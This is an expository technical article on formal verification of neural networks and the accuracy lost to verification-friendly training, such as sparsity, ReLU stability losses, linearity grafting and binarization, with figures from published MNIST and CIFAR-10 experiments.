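# The measured accuracy cost of training neural networks to be verifiable

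## What makes a network verifiable, and how its accuracy cost is measured

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to show that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some set, including untested inputs. A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a simple function, the activation, to each result. The most common activation is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Proofs about networks with many ReLUs often take impractically long, so researchers have trained networks under restrictions that make the proofs practical. These restrictions usually lower the network's accuracy, which is the share of inputs it classifies correctly. How much accuracy is lost depends on the property being proved, the proving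 tool, and the unrestricted network used for comparison.

### The verification query

A verification query consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the outputs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) posed such queries about 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It proved, for example, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

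For image classifiers the usual query is local robustness. Take an image x₀ with correct label y₀ and a perturbation radius ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. The allowed inputs then form a box around x₀ (the l-infinity ball of radius ε). The network computes one score per class, the logit, and the highest logit decides the label. The network is locally robust at x₀ if y₀ keeps the highest logit everywhere in the box. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, reduce this to the sign of a single number:

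minimum over all x′ in the box and all wrong classes i of [ logit of y₀ at x′ − logit of i at x′ ]

If the number is positive, no allowed change alters the label. If it is negative, the x′ that produces it is a counterexample.

### Why exact answers are hard

Finding a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem quickly, but a fast general method for finding solutions would also give fast methods for a huge family of problems that nobody can yet solve quickly. Katz and colleagues argued this by translating 3-SAT into networks. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy all of them. If true is 1 and false is 0, then for a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) equals 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none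 is. An input solves the puzzle if the outputs for all n clauses add up to n. Two further ReLUs per input keep the real-valued inputs close to 0 or 1.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in this proof. Their repair shows that the difficulty lies in choosing which ReLUs are on (passing their input through) and which are off (giving zero). Once that choice is fixed for every ReLU, the whole network is a linear formula, and linear programming settles the query in polynomial time. But each undecided ReLU can double the number of on-off patterns, so thirty of them allow more than a billion. Sälzer and Lange also proved that the query takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound.

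Proving robustness is the reverse of finding a counterexample, because a proof has to exclude every pattern. Complexity theorists call the class of such problems co-NP, and Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, placed local robustness in it for piecewise-linear networks. Wurm also showed that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the network has no nonlinear activations. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is hard in the worst case even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, studied several closely related problems, such as deciding whether a network's output is ever positive. They showed that plain enumeration is essentially the best possible method for these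 problems under a standard conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The running time of that enumeration grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which ranges from a handful for an aircraft controller to thousands for a small colour photograph.

The 3-SAT construction relies on weights that line up exactly, but exact verification can remain hard when the weights are slightly noisy. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) analyzed networks with random noise of standard deviation 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) added to all weights and biases. Unless randomized algorithms can solve every NP problem quickly, no exact verifier has an expected running time that is polynomial for every network perturbed in this way. The theorem concerns the worst starting network that an adversary could pick, and Soltanalian makes no claim about typical trained networks.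 Training can still steer a network towards the easy cases.

### Interval arithmetic by hand

*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) gives the example y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic computes lower and upper bounds through the network one step at a time. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies in [−2, 2], the ReLU output lies in [0, 2], and subtracting that from 2 gives y in [0, 2]. These bounds are exact, since the inputs (1, 1) give y = 0 and (−1, −1) give y = 2. The ReLU is nevertheless unstable because its input range includes both negative and positive numbers, so the bounds do not determine whether it is on or off.

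Add one neuron and the limits become loose. Let y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁). The added term lies in [0, 1], so interval arithmetic gives y in [0, 3]. But y = 0 would require x₁ + x₂ = 2 and x₁ ≤ 0 at once, which is impossible, and the true minimum is 1. The slack arises because the method treats the two neurons as independent although they share an input. Suppose now that the property to prove is y ≥ 0.5. It is true, and intervals alone cannot show it. Splitting on both ReLUs gives four cases:

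| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | ReLU(x₁) | y becomes | smallest y |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2 − x₂ | 1 |
| on | off | 2 − x₁ − x₂, with x₁ ≤ 0 | 1 |
| off | on | 2 + x₁, with x₁ ≥ 0 | 2 |
| off | off | 2 | 2 |

All four satisfy the property, which completes the proof.

Interval arithmetic on its own is an incomplete verifier, meaning that its proofs are sound but it cannot prove some true properties. Given enough time, a complete verifier finds either a proof or a counterexample. Many complete verifiers use branch and bound, as Kaulen and colleagues describe. The program quickly computes bounds, stops if they suffice, and otherwise splits the problem, for instance on an unstable ReLU, and bounds each part. The number of unstable ReLUs therefore matters more than the size of the network. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU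 Stability*, expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs of which 100 need splitting to be much easier to verify than one with 200 that all need splitting.

The toy network also shows why making a network easier to verify can reduce its accuracy. With a bias of 2 inside its ReLU, the incoming range becomes [0, 4], so the ReLU is always on and no split is necessary. But y is then −x₁ − x₂, and the function has lost its only bend. Stable ReLUs do not force a real classifier to be linear everywhere, because it can keep its bends outside the small boxes around the images, but they do limit the functions it can represent.

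*Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) points out that even complete, or "exact", verifiers for real-valued networks do not model the rounding errors of the computer that runs the network, so attackers can construct counterexamples for networks that a verifier has declared robust.

### Four restrictions

Binarization limits each weight and activation to two values. Each neuron then reduces to comparing a count with a threshold, which involves no floating-point arithmetic. Jia and Rinard pass this comparison to a SAT solver, a solver for true-or-false formulas.

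Weight sparsity means that a large share of the weights are exactly zero. Zeros shrink the systems of linear constraints that many complete verifiers solve repeatedly. Xiao and colleagues combined sparsity with a training term that encourages stable ReLUs.

Piecewise-linear layers use activations made of straight segments, such as the ReLU, instead of smooth curves such as the sigmoid and tanh. This removes the exponential function from the verification query. It is unclear whether an exact algorithm exists for queries with those smooth functions. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that the decidability of such queries is equivalent to a problem of Alfred Tarski's, open since the 1950s.

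Certified training includes bounds in the training loss, so the network adapts to the bounding method. Interval bounds can be quite weak for ordinary networks, but Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) found in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that suitable training makes them tight, so the verifier needs much less splitting.

Sälzer and Lange showed that verification remains NP-hard in the worst case even for networks whose weights and biases take only three values, one negative, one positive and zero. Such restrictions do affect how hard the queries on a particular trained network are.

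### Benchmarks and accuracy measures

Four collections of labelled images recur in the measurements:

- MNIST has 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, in ten classes.
- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of animals and vehicles, 32 by 32 pixels, also in ten classes.
- Tiny ImageNet has about 100,000 training images of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes, cut down from ImageNet.
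- ImageNet, in its usual form, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, which most networks receive at roughly 224 by 224 pixels.

Radii are fractions of the full brightness scale. A radius of 2/255 lets each colour value move by two of its 255 steps.

Natural accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that a verifier proves the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that the model still classifies correctly under every attack tried. The true robust accuracy lies between the certified and empirical figures, because an attack can miss a counterexample and a verifier can run out of time.

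The gap between empirical robust accuracy and certified accuracy depends heavily on the training. Adversarial training, which feeds the network perturbed images found by an attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD), gives robustness without proof. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues measured an empirical robust accuracy of 72.41% for a PGD-trained network and a certified accuracy of about zero. They also trained a network of the same architecture with interval bounds, and its figures were 56.10% and 55.99%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within about a tenth of a point. The figure of about zero is based on only the first ten images, none of which the verifier could certify within 1,000 seconds per image. Ten failures alone would be compatible with a certified accuracy of up to roughly 25%, but the result was the same for two adversarial training methods on three datasets,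 so a figure near zero is believable at that time limit.

### Robustness cost and verifiability cost

Unlike an ordinary network, a certified network resists perturbations, and a verifier can prove that it does. Robustness and provability can each lower natural accuracy. Adversarially trained networks make it possible to measure the two losses separately, because they are robust but a verifier usually can't prove it. The robustness cost is the natural accuracy lost by switching from standard training (training for natural accuracy only) to adversarial training with the same architecture. The verifiability cost is the further natural accuracy lost when the robustness must also be provable. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

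| Training (invented figures, %) | Natural | Empirical robust | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92 | 3 | 0 |
| Adversarial | 86 | 62 | 1 |
| Certified | 75 | 56 | 54 |

The robustness cost is 92 − 86 = 6 points and the verifiability cost is 86 − 75 = 11 points, for a total of 17. The 8-point gap between the adversarial model's empirical robust accuracy (62) and the certified model's certified accuracy (54) is a difference in robustness, so it is not included in the total.

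The split is approximate, mainly because the subtraction does not hold robustness fixed. In the CIFAR-10 results of Mao and colleagues, their certified model with the highest natural accuracy at 2/255 had 67.69% empirical robust accuracy, almost five points below the PGD-trained model. The verifiability cost includes the certified model's loss of natural accuracy but not its loss of robustness. At 8/255, the corresponding robust accuracies were nearly equal, at 36.02% and 35.93%.

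The halfway point also depends on the choice of adversarial method. On MNIST at radius 0.1, EDAC, a more recent method than PGD, reached 99.58% natural accuracy against 99.50% for standard training, so the robustness cost is slightly negative, by eight test images in 10,000. Certified training yields a range of models because its settings trade natural accuracy against certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare Pareto fronts, the sets of models for which no other model found is better on one measure without being worse on the other. Researchers who pick different points on the same front will report different verifiability costs for the same method.

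The accuracy lost to binarization or sparsity can also depend on whether the network has had robustness training. Both restrictions can reduce accuracy in a network without it, and the loss may be different when adversarial training already uses part of the network's capacity. The cleanest comparison is between a restricted network and an unrestricted one with the same robustness training.

### The choice of baseline

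Comparing networks of the same architecture isolates the effect of training. Most studies of certified training do this with CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network that Kaulen and colleagues call the de facto standard. Mao and colleagues found that it reached 91.27% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with standard training. If researchers settled on a small architecture because larger ones were too hard to verify, the comparison omits the accuracy lost through that choice, because the baseline network is just as small.

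A comparison with the best model available at the time captures it, but also includes the effects of model size, extra data and years of tuning. If the best model in the invented example reached 98%, the total loss would rise from 17 to 23 points, and none of the six added points would be due to the training method.

Equal compute is harder to arrange. Kaulen and colleagues ran 300 training trials for each certified method on each benchmark, and Mao and colleagues ran up to 250. These comparisons rarely include a search that large for the standard network, though one might well improve its accuracy.

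The perturbation radius can affect accuracy more than the choice of training method does. With MTL-IBP, which mixes an adversarial loss with an interval loss, Mao and colleagues obtained 78.82% natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 54.28% at 8/255. Compared with the same standard network, these are drops of about 12 and 37 points, so a reported drop in accuracy is hard to interpret without the radius.

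The verifier's time limit affects certified accuracy because every unfinished proof counts as a failure, but the effect is small for networks from certified training. Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image and the Pareto fronts stayed the same, while the total verification time for the MTL-IBP models at 2/255 fell from 1,311 to 208 hours. Tiny ImageNet required a limit of 250 seconds. Networks trained without certified training are far more sensitive to the limit, and a low certified accuracy for one of them may mean only that the verifier ran out of time.

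## Sparse weights and stable ReLUs

The accuracy lost to sparsity and stability is among the easiest to measure, because developers can add these restrictions to ordinary adversarial training one step at a time. Xiao and colleagues did this on a small network with two convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 100 neurons. Their exact verifier translates each query into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a list of linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1.

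### How zeros and stable neurons shorten the search

Suppose a ReLU has input p and output q, and the verifier knows that p lies between l and u. If l is negative and u is positive, the ReLU is unstable, and the program needs a 0-or-1 variable a to describe it:

q ≥ 0, q ≥ p, q ≤ u·a, q ≤ p − l·(1 − a)

Setting a = 1 forces q = p, so the ReLU is on, while a = 0 forces q = 0, so it is off. A stable ReLU needs no such variable, because the same equation holds for every allowed input. Each unstable ReLU that training removes halves the worst-case search, as *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) notes, so removing ten divides it by 1,024.

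Weight sparsity speeds up building the program as well as searching for a solution, because the verifier first solves many smaller linear programs to find l and u for each ReLU.

Xiao and colleagues began with adversarial training and added three steps:

- ℓ1 regularization adds the sum of the absolute weights, times a small factor, to the training loss. Its pull on a weight stays constant as the weight shrinks, so many weights end up at or near zero. They used the largest factor that did not hurt test accuracy.
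- Small-weight pruning sets every weight below 0.001 in absolute value to exactly zero.
- ReLU pruning replaces a ReLU by the constant zero if fewer than 10% of the training images turn it on, and by the identity (q = p) if fewer than 10% turn it off. Either replacement removes the binary variable for good.

The results on MNIST at radius 0.1 were as follows, with unstable ReLUs and times averaged per image:

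| Training | Natural (%) | Certified (%) | Unstable ReLUs | Build time (s) | Solve time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only | 99.17 | 19.00 | 1,517.9 | 650.93 | 2,970.43 |
| + ℓ1 regularization | 99.00 | 82.17 | 505.3 | 79.13 | 21.99 |
| + small-weight pruning | 98.99 | 89.13 | 502.7 | 19.30 | 11.71 |
| + ReLU pruning | 98.94 | 91.58 | 278.2 | 9.61 | 6.43 |

In this table, the verifier ran for up to an hour per image on the first network, using only the first 100 test images, and for up to 120 seconds per image on the other three, using all 10,000. The longer limit favours the first network, so equal limits would not reduce the gain in certified accuracy. The speedup would look smaller, though, because an unfinished search counts as up to 3,600 seconds in the first row and only 120 in the others.

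The count of unstable ReLUs helps separate the effects of sparsity and stability. ℓ1 regularization removed two thirds of them, so it improved stability as well as sparsity. Small-weight pruning left the count almost unchanged, yet it nearly halved solve time and raised certified accuracy by seven points, which suggests that these gains came from the smaller linear systems. ReLU pruning then removed almost half of the remaining unstable ReLUs. Together, the three steps lowered natural accuracy by 0.23 points, or 23 test images in 10,000.

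Adversarial training may be why this sparsity reduced accuracy so little. In a linear model, changing every input by at most ε moves an output by at most ε times the sum of its absolute weights. Training that model to resist such changes is equivalent to ℓ1 regularization. Xiao and colleagues also found many sparse layers in nonlinear networks after adversarial training alone, but the layers had too few zero weights for fast verification.

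### The stability loss

The fourth technique penalizes unstable ReLUs directly. The product of the signs of u and l would identify them exactly, but it is flat almost everywhere, so training could not tell in which direction to move the weights. Xiao and colleagues used a smooth substitute for each ReLU, which they call the RS loss:

−tanh(1 + u·l)

For a ReLU with bounds −2 and 2, the product of the bounds is −4 and the loss is about +1, its maximum. With bounds 1 and 3, the product is 3 and the loss is about −1. Lowering the total loss therefore pushes each neuron's two bounds towards the same side of zero.

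The bounds used during training come from interval arithmetic and are often too wide. In the third layer of one stabilized MNIST network, simple intervals marked about 34 ReLUs as unstable when the exact count was 15. The loss also penalizes the wrongly marked ReLUs, which restricts the network for no benefit. Xiao and colleagues reduced the error by cancelling shared terms. If two neurons that are always on compute x + 2 and 2 − x for x between 0 and 1, their sum is exactly 4, but simple intervals give 3 to 5. The tighter bounds need more memory, and on CIFAR-10 the batch size had to drop from 128 to 16 images.

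On MNIST at radius 0.1, a heavy weight on the RS loss cut unstable ReLUs by 84% and made solving 65 times faster, but lowered natural accuracy by 1.00 point. With a lighter weight, natural accuracy fell by only 0.26 points, solving became 13 times faster, and certified accuracy rose from 91.58% to 94.33%. The lighter weight removed about 177 unstable ReLUs per image, which shrank the worst-case search by a factor of about 2^177. Solving sped up by only a factor of 13 because the typical search is far smaller than the worst case. These speedups exclude the time to build the program. Including it, the lighter weight cut the average time per image from about 16 seconds to 5.5, roughly a factor of three.

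The next table shows the effect of adding the RS loss to networks that already used the three earlier steps. The time limit was 120 seconds per image throughout.

| Dataset and radius | Natural (%) | Certified (%) | Unstable ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.94 → 98.68 | 91.58 → 94.33 | 278 → 101 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 98.40 → 98.10 | 86.45 → 89.79 | 198 → 108 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.75 → 97.33 | 77.99 → 80.68 | 161 → 102 |
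| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.64 → 61.12 | 45.53 → 45.93 | 360 → 234 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.69 → 40.45 | 7.09 → 20.27 | 666 → 54 |

Both networks in each row had adversarial training, so the drop in natural accuracy comes from training for verifiability. The drop is below half a point on MNIST, and 3.5 and 10.2 points on CIFAR-10.

At 2/255, the RS loss lowered the CIFAR-10 network's natural accuracy by 3.52 points and raised its certified accuracy by 0.40 points, a poor tradeoff unless verification speed matters. At 8/255, certified accuracy nearly tripled, mostly because the verifier could finish proofs that had previously timed out. The network itself probably did not become more robust. Counterexamples found by the verifier cap its true robust accuracy at 22.74% with the RS loss. Without the RS loss, the true figure is known only to be between 7.09% and 31.28%, because most searches ran out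 of time. Robust accuracy under PGD fell from 31.28% to 26.78% when the RS loss was added.

### Why CIFAR-10 paid more

Xiao and colleagues suggest that most networks have more capacity than they need, so training can simplify them at little cost in accuracy. This is consistent with the MNIST results, where a small network classifies about 99% of the digits correctly. The same architecture reached only 64.64% on CIFAR-10 before they added the RS loss, which suggests it had little capacity to spare. They also suspect that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier needs more unstable ReLUs. The radius alone cannot explain the difference between the two datasets, because MNIST accuracy fell by only 0.42 points at radius 0.3, which is almost ten times 8/255.

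Part of the difference comes from the settings. Xiao and colleagues weighted the RS loss eight to seventeen times more heavily on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST at radius 0.1. This removed 92% of the unstable ReLUs on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, against 64% on MNIST at 0.1. A CIFAR-10 version trained with simpler interval bounds had 278 unstable ReLUs instead of 54. Its natural accuracy was 46.19%, almost six points higher, and its certified accuracy was 18.90%, only 1.4 points lower. More than half of the ten-point drop in natural accuracy therefore brought little gain in certified accuracy.

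If limited capacity were the only cause of the accuracy loss, a larger network should lose less accuracy. Xiao and colleagues used the RS loss to train a larger network with four convolutional layers. Its natural accuracy was 61.41% at 2/255 and 42.81% at 8/255, slightly higher than the small network's in both cases, but its certified accuracy was slightly lower. This is weak evidence against the capacity explanation, because memory limits forced them to use the looser interval bounds and they reported no large CIFAR-10 network trained without the RS loss.

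Later work changed the penalty. The RS loss is almost flat for strongly unstable neurons, so it does little to stabilize them. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) instead penalizes the smaller of −l and u, the distance to the nearest stable state, and the gradient of this penalty does not shrink for strongly unstable neurons. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, object that the RS loss depends on bounds computed for one radius and works less well when the radius changes. Their method, which needs no bounds, searches for a perturbed image on which the neurons behave as differently as possible from how they behave on the original, then trains the network to reduce the difference. They report verification up to 450% faster with accuracy preserved, on networks of 0.16 to 2.4 million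 weights. This does not establish that neurons can be stabilized on CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy.

### Pruning during training

Xiao and colleagues used sparsity mainly for speed. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, asked whether it could also raise certified accuracy. They trained a seven-layer network, removed some of its weights, reset the rest to their initial values, and repeated the process. With interval arithmetic, the width of a layer's output range is the width of its input range multiplied by the absolute values of the weights. Setting a weight to zero therefore narrows the output range and makes it less likely to include zero.

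The effect on natural accuracy depended on the training. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255 they obtained these figures:

| Training | Weights kept | Natural (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 100% | 82.4 | 1.5 |
| Adversarial, smallest weights removed | 3% | 62.2 | 23.5 |
| Certified | 100% | 54.1 | 43.0 |
| Certified, smallest weights removed | 13% | 61.0 | 50.1 |
| Certified, with a stability loss as well | 21% | 62.2 | 51.2 |

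Sparsity lowered natural accuracy by 20 points under adversarial training but raised it by seven under certified training. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to the conflict between stability and expressiveness. Under certified training, the unpruned network has already lost much of this accuracy, and the narrower intervals that come with pruning may leave it freer to fit the images. On SVHN, a dataset of house number photographs, pruning under certified training raised natural accuracy from 76.3% to as much as 86.0%.

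The gains under certified training probably overstate what sparsity contributes. Li and colleagues averaged five random seeds for certified training, but they verified only 200 images per dataset. From each series of pruned networks, they reported the one with the highest certified accuracy on those same images, which favours pruning. Their unpruned baseline was also weak, almost 25 points below the natural accuracy that Mao and colleagues later reached at this radius without pruning, so part of the gain may come from correcting poor training. At 8/255, removing the smallest weights hardly helped: natural accuracy fell from 36.1% to 35.0% and certified accuracy rose from 29.3% to 29.8%. The version with a stability loss improved both, to 39.0% and 31.5%.

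That stability loss is an RS loss adjusted for batch normalization, which rescales each channel of a network during training. Li and colleagues divide u·l by the square of the channel's scale, which penalizes neurons in unimportant channels more heavily. The ordinary RS loss combined with pruning reached 58.6% natural and 46.3% certified accuracy at 2/255, worse than pruning alone.

### Sparsifying a finished network

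The method in *VNN* (verification-friendly neural networks), by Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2023), does not require retraining. It takes a trained network and minimizes the sum of the absolute values of its weights and biases, one layer at a time, while keeping every neuron's on-off state and the predicted class unchanged for each image in a validation set. Fixing the on-off states makes the problem a linear program. Processing took between 40 seconds and about ten minutes for each of the six MNIST networks, which had two to eight hidden layers.

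For a network with eight layers of 200 neurons, the share of test images that an incomplete verifier could prove robust at radius 0.01 rose from 22.5% to 80%. Baninajjar and colleagues say the accuracy of the sparse MNIST networks on 200 test images was in the same range as before.

Some of this improvement comes from greater robustness, because the original networks had no robustness training. Baninajjar and colleagues ran a complete verifier on their smallest network with 1,800 queries, one for each of nine wrong classes on 200 images. It proved robustness in 41 queries for the original network and 1,237 for the sparse one. In 269 queries it found a counterexample for the original network and proved the sparse one robust, and the reverse never happened. Timeouts fell from 954 to 288. For the larger networks, more than three quarters of the queries exceeded the ten-minute limit.

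The method reduced average accuracy from 85.7% to 82.5% for networks that detect epileptic seizures in brain recordings, and raised it from 91.5% to 92.0% for networks that detect irregular heartbeats. These differences are small. Each patient had a separate network, and the seizure test sets held about 50 recordings on average, so 3.2 points is fewer than two recordings per patient. Which weights were removed mattered far more than how many. When Baninajjar and colleagues simply deleted the smallest weights of the seizure networks until they were about as sparse as the method made them, accuracy fell to 68.4%.

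The validation set has to be large enough for the network. When Baninajjar and colleagues loosened the limits on how far neuron values could move in a network with nine hidden layers, its accuracy fell from above 90% to about 80%. They attribute the fall to having only 200 validation images.

### Replacing ReLUs by linear functions

Pruning a neuron replaces its ReLU with zero. In *Linearity Grafting*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) instead replaced the ReLU with a straight line, a·x + b, and learned a and b separately for each neuron. A line needs no case split and, unlike zero, still passes information on. They started with an adversarially trained network and ranked its ReLUs by how many images each was unstable on and how much it influenced the output. They then replaced the ReLUs that were often unstable but had little influence, and trained the network further.

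Linearizing half of the ReLUs had very different prices on different networks. All but the MNIST result are for radius 2/255, with certified accuracy measured on 1,000 images at 300 seconds each:

| Network and dataset | Natural (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven layers, MNIST (radius 0.1) | 99.29 → 98.68 | 0.10 → 82.30 |
| Seven layers, SVHN | 89.71 → 78.75 | 16.70 → 57.80 |
| Four layers, CIFAR-10 | 79.95 → 74.08 | 37.40 → 50.40 |
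| Seven layers, CIFAR-10 | 84.90 → 62.23 | 1.30 → 39.12 |

On MNIST, accuracy again fell very little. On CIFAR-10, the larger network started out more accurate than the smaller one but ended up with lower natural and certified accuracy. Raising the share of linear neurons to 80% lowered its natural accuracy to 55.20% and added only two percentage points of certified accuracy.

Chen and colleagues pruned small weights in the four-layer network with half its ReLUs linearized, which raised natural accuracy from 74.08% to 76.29% and certified accuracy from 50.40% to 52.50%. Replacing the same share of ReLUs with zero instead of a line with a learned slope gave 73.19% and 48.40%, about one and two points lower than the linearized network before pruning. At 8/255, linearizing half of the ReLUs lowered natural accuracy from 66.47% to 58.87% and raised certified accuracy only from 0.30% to 4.70%.

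Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, chose the neurons differently. They favoured unstable ReLUs whose range of possible values, multiplied by the outgoing weights, contributes most to loose bounds in the next layer. They also tried a loss that pushes the remaining ReLUs towards stability, together with ℓ1 regularization and pruning of 30% of the weights. Their CIFAR-10 results at 2/255 include a network with 17 million weights:

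| Treatment | Four layers: natural / certified (%) | 17 million weights: natural / certified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 80.13 / 36.70 | 89.56 / 0.20 |
| Original grafting, rerun | 73.49 / 48.10 | 78.65 / 9.40 |
| New choice of neurons | 73.16 / 51.60 | 79.62 / 32.30 |
| New choice, stability loss and sparsity | 71.09 / 52.00 | 68.86 / 51.40 |

The large network began 9.4 points ahead in natural accuracy and finished 2.2 points behind, with about the same certified accuracy and only 1.21% of its ReLUs still unstable. Training it to be verifiable lowered its natural accuracy by 20.7 points, compared with 9.0 for the small network, which is strong evidence that extra weights alone do not let a network stabilize its ReLUs with little loss of accuracy. The middle rows are less certain. Chen and colleagues had reported 62.62% natural and 28.30% certified accuracy for original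 grafting on this architecture, far from the rerun's results, so the two groups evidently reached different points on the trade-off.

Han and Kim's full method does not always outperform the simpler original grafting with the RS loss. On MNIST, it reached 97.65% natural and 81.80% certified accuracy, compared with 99.30% and 95.30% for the simpler method.

Chen and colleagues reported in 2022 that grafting beat a certified-training baseline on the four-layer network by 16 points in natural accuracy and almost three points in certified accuracy, after 1.1 hours of training instead of 16.3. Han and Kim compared grafting with newer certified-training methods on the same architecture and found that the newer methods had five to six points more certified accuracy at about 71% natural accuracy. MTL-IBP reached 71.52% natural and 57.00% certified accuracy, and training with Mao and colleagues' library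 reached 70.99% and 58.30%. Grafting was still much faster to train, taking 39 minutes without the stability loss, compared with more than 180 minutes for certified training.

*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) emphasizes that a proof obtained after grafting or stability training applies to the altered network, so a developer has to deploy that network and accept its accuracy. It proposes instead that the verifier look for neurons that are stable within part of the input box during its search, which leaves the network and its accuracy unchanged.

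### Accuracy at high sparsity is not verifiability

Research on compression often shows that networks can lose most of their weights and keep their accuracy. Han and Kim cite a method called HARP that removes up to 99% of the weights with minimal loss of accuracy under attack. These results do not show that the compressed networks can be verified. A neuron with three incoming weights can be just as unstable as one with three hundred, and an unstable neuron needs a binary variable in either case. Chen and colleagues add that sparse weights do not necessarily make neurons stable, especially in convolutional networks.

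Baninajjar and colleagues tested this on an MNIST network with seven layers of 200 neurons and on nine pruned copies, from which other researchers had removed the smallest 10% to 90% of the weights. The copies kept their high accuracy, but none was easier to verify than the original. Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020) had earlier found, in *Verification of Neural Networks*, that pruning helped only with some combinations of pruning method and verifier.

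Removing neurons does not guarantee high certified accuracy either. Chen and colleagues pruned the half of the activations that least influenced the output in the network with 17 million weights. Natural accuracy was still 86.38%, but certified accuracy was 1.00%. When ℓ1 regularization succeeded on MNIST in 2018, the network was small and the penalty also removed two thirds of the unstable ReLUs.

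A pruned copy can still be useful when the deployed network stays dense. *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks* (2025) reports that searching a pruned copy first usually found adversarial inputs for the original MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks faster than searching the originals directly. This method does not reduce the dense network's accuracy, but it can only find counterexamples, because a proof about the pruned copy does not carry over to the original.

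## Binarized networks

Stability training and grafting reduce the number of neurons a verifier has to split on. In a binarized neural network (BNN), every neuron is either on or off and every weight is +1 or −1 (or 0 if the network is also sparse), so a SAT solver can verify the network exactly. In the most careful comparison so far, binarization lowered natural accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points on MNIST and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

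### A neuron as a count

A BNN layer adds up its weighted inputs, rescales and shifts each sum (batch normalization), and keeps only the sign. The rescaling uses real numbers, but a whole-number threshold can replace them. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2018) work through an example in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*. A neuron has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each −1 or +1, with weights +1 and −1. After rescaling, the neuron is on exactly when x₁ − x₂ is at least about −1.27. Because x₁ − x₂ is always a whole number, rounding the threshold up to −1 doesn't change the neuron's output. If b₁ stands for "x₁ is +1" and b₂ for "x₂ is +1", the neuron is on exactly when "b₁ or not b₂" is true.

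The same steps work for any number of inputs. An input with weight +1 contributes its variable, an input with weight −1 contributes the negation, and an input with weight 0 drops out. These terms are called literals, and the neuron obeys

on ⇔ (number of true literals) ≥ D

for some whole number D. Comparing the scores of two classes in the last layer also reduces to a count and a threshold.

Standard SAT solvers accept only clauses, which are lists of literals where at least one must be true. Narodytska and colleagues therefore translated each count into clauses with helper variables. The variable r(i, j) means that at least j of the first i literals are true. It holds if r(i−1, j) holds, or if literal i is true and r(i−1, j−1) holds. A count over n literals with threshold D needs roughly n × D helper variables, so the formulas grow quickly. For a network with hidden layers of 200, 100,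 100 and 100 neurons, the formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses.

A robustness query adds clauses for the allowed pixel values and for a wrong label. Any solution is a counterexample, and if the solver proves that none exists, the network is robust on that image. Narodytska and colleagues tested 200 correctly classified images from each of three versions of MNIST, with 300 seconds per image. The networks' natural accuracies were 95.7% on ordinary digits, 71% on rotated digits and 70% on digits with photographic backgrounds. When each pixel could move by one brightness step, the solver settled 180 of the 200 queries on ordinary digits. It proved robustness for 138 of the 200 images with photographic backgrounds, which implies a certified accuracy of very roughly 48%, since the network misclassified 30% of the test images. At five steps, it proved robustness for only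 three images. Narodytska and colleagues describe no robustness training, so these low figures do not measure the accuracy lost to binarization itself.

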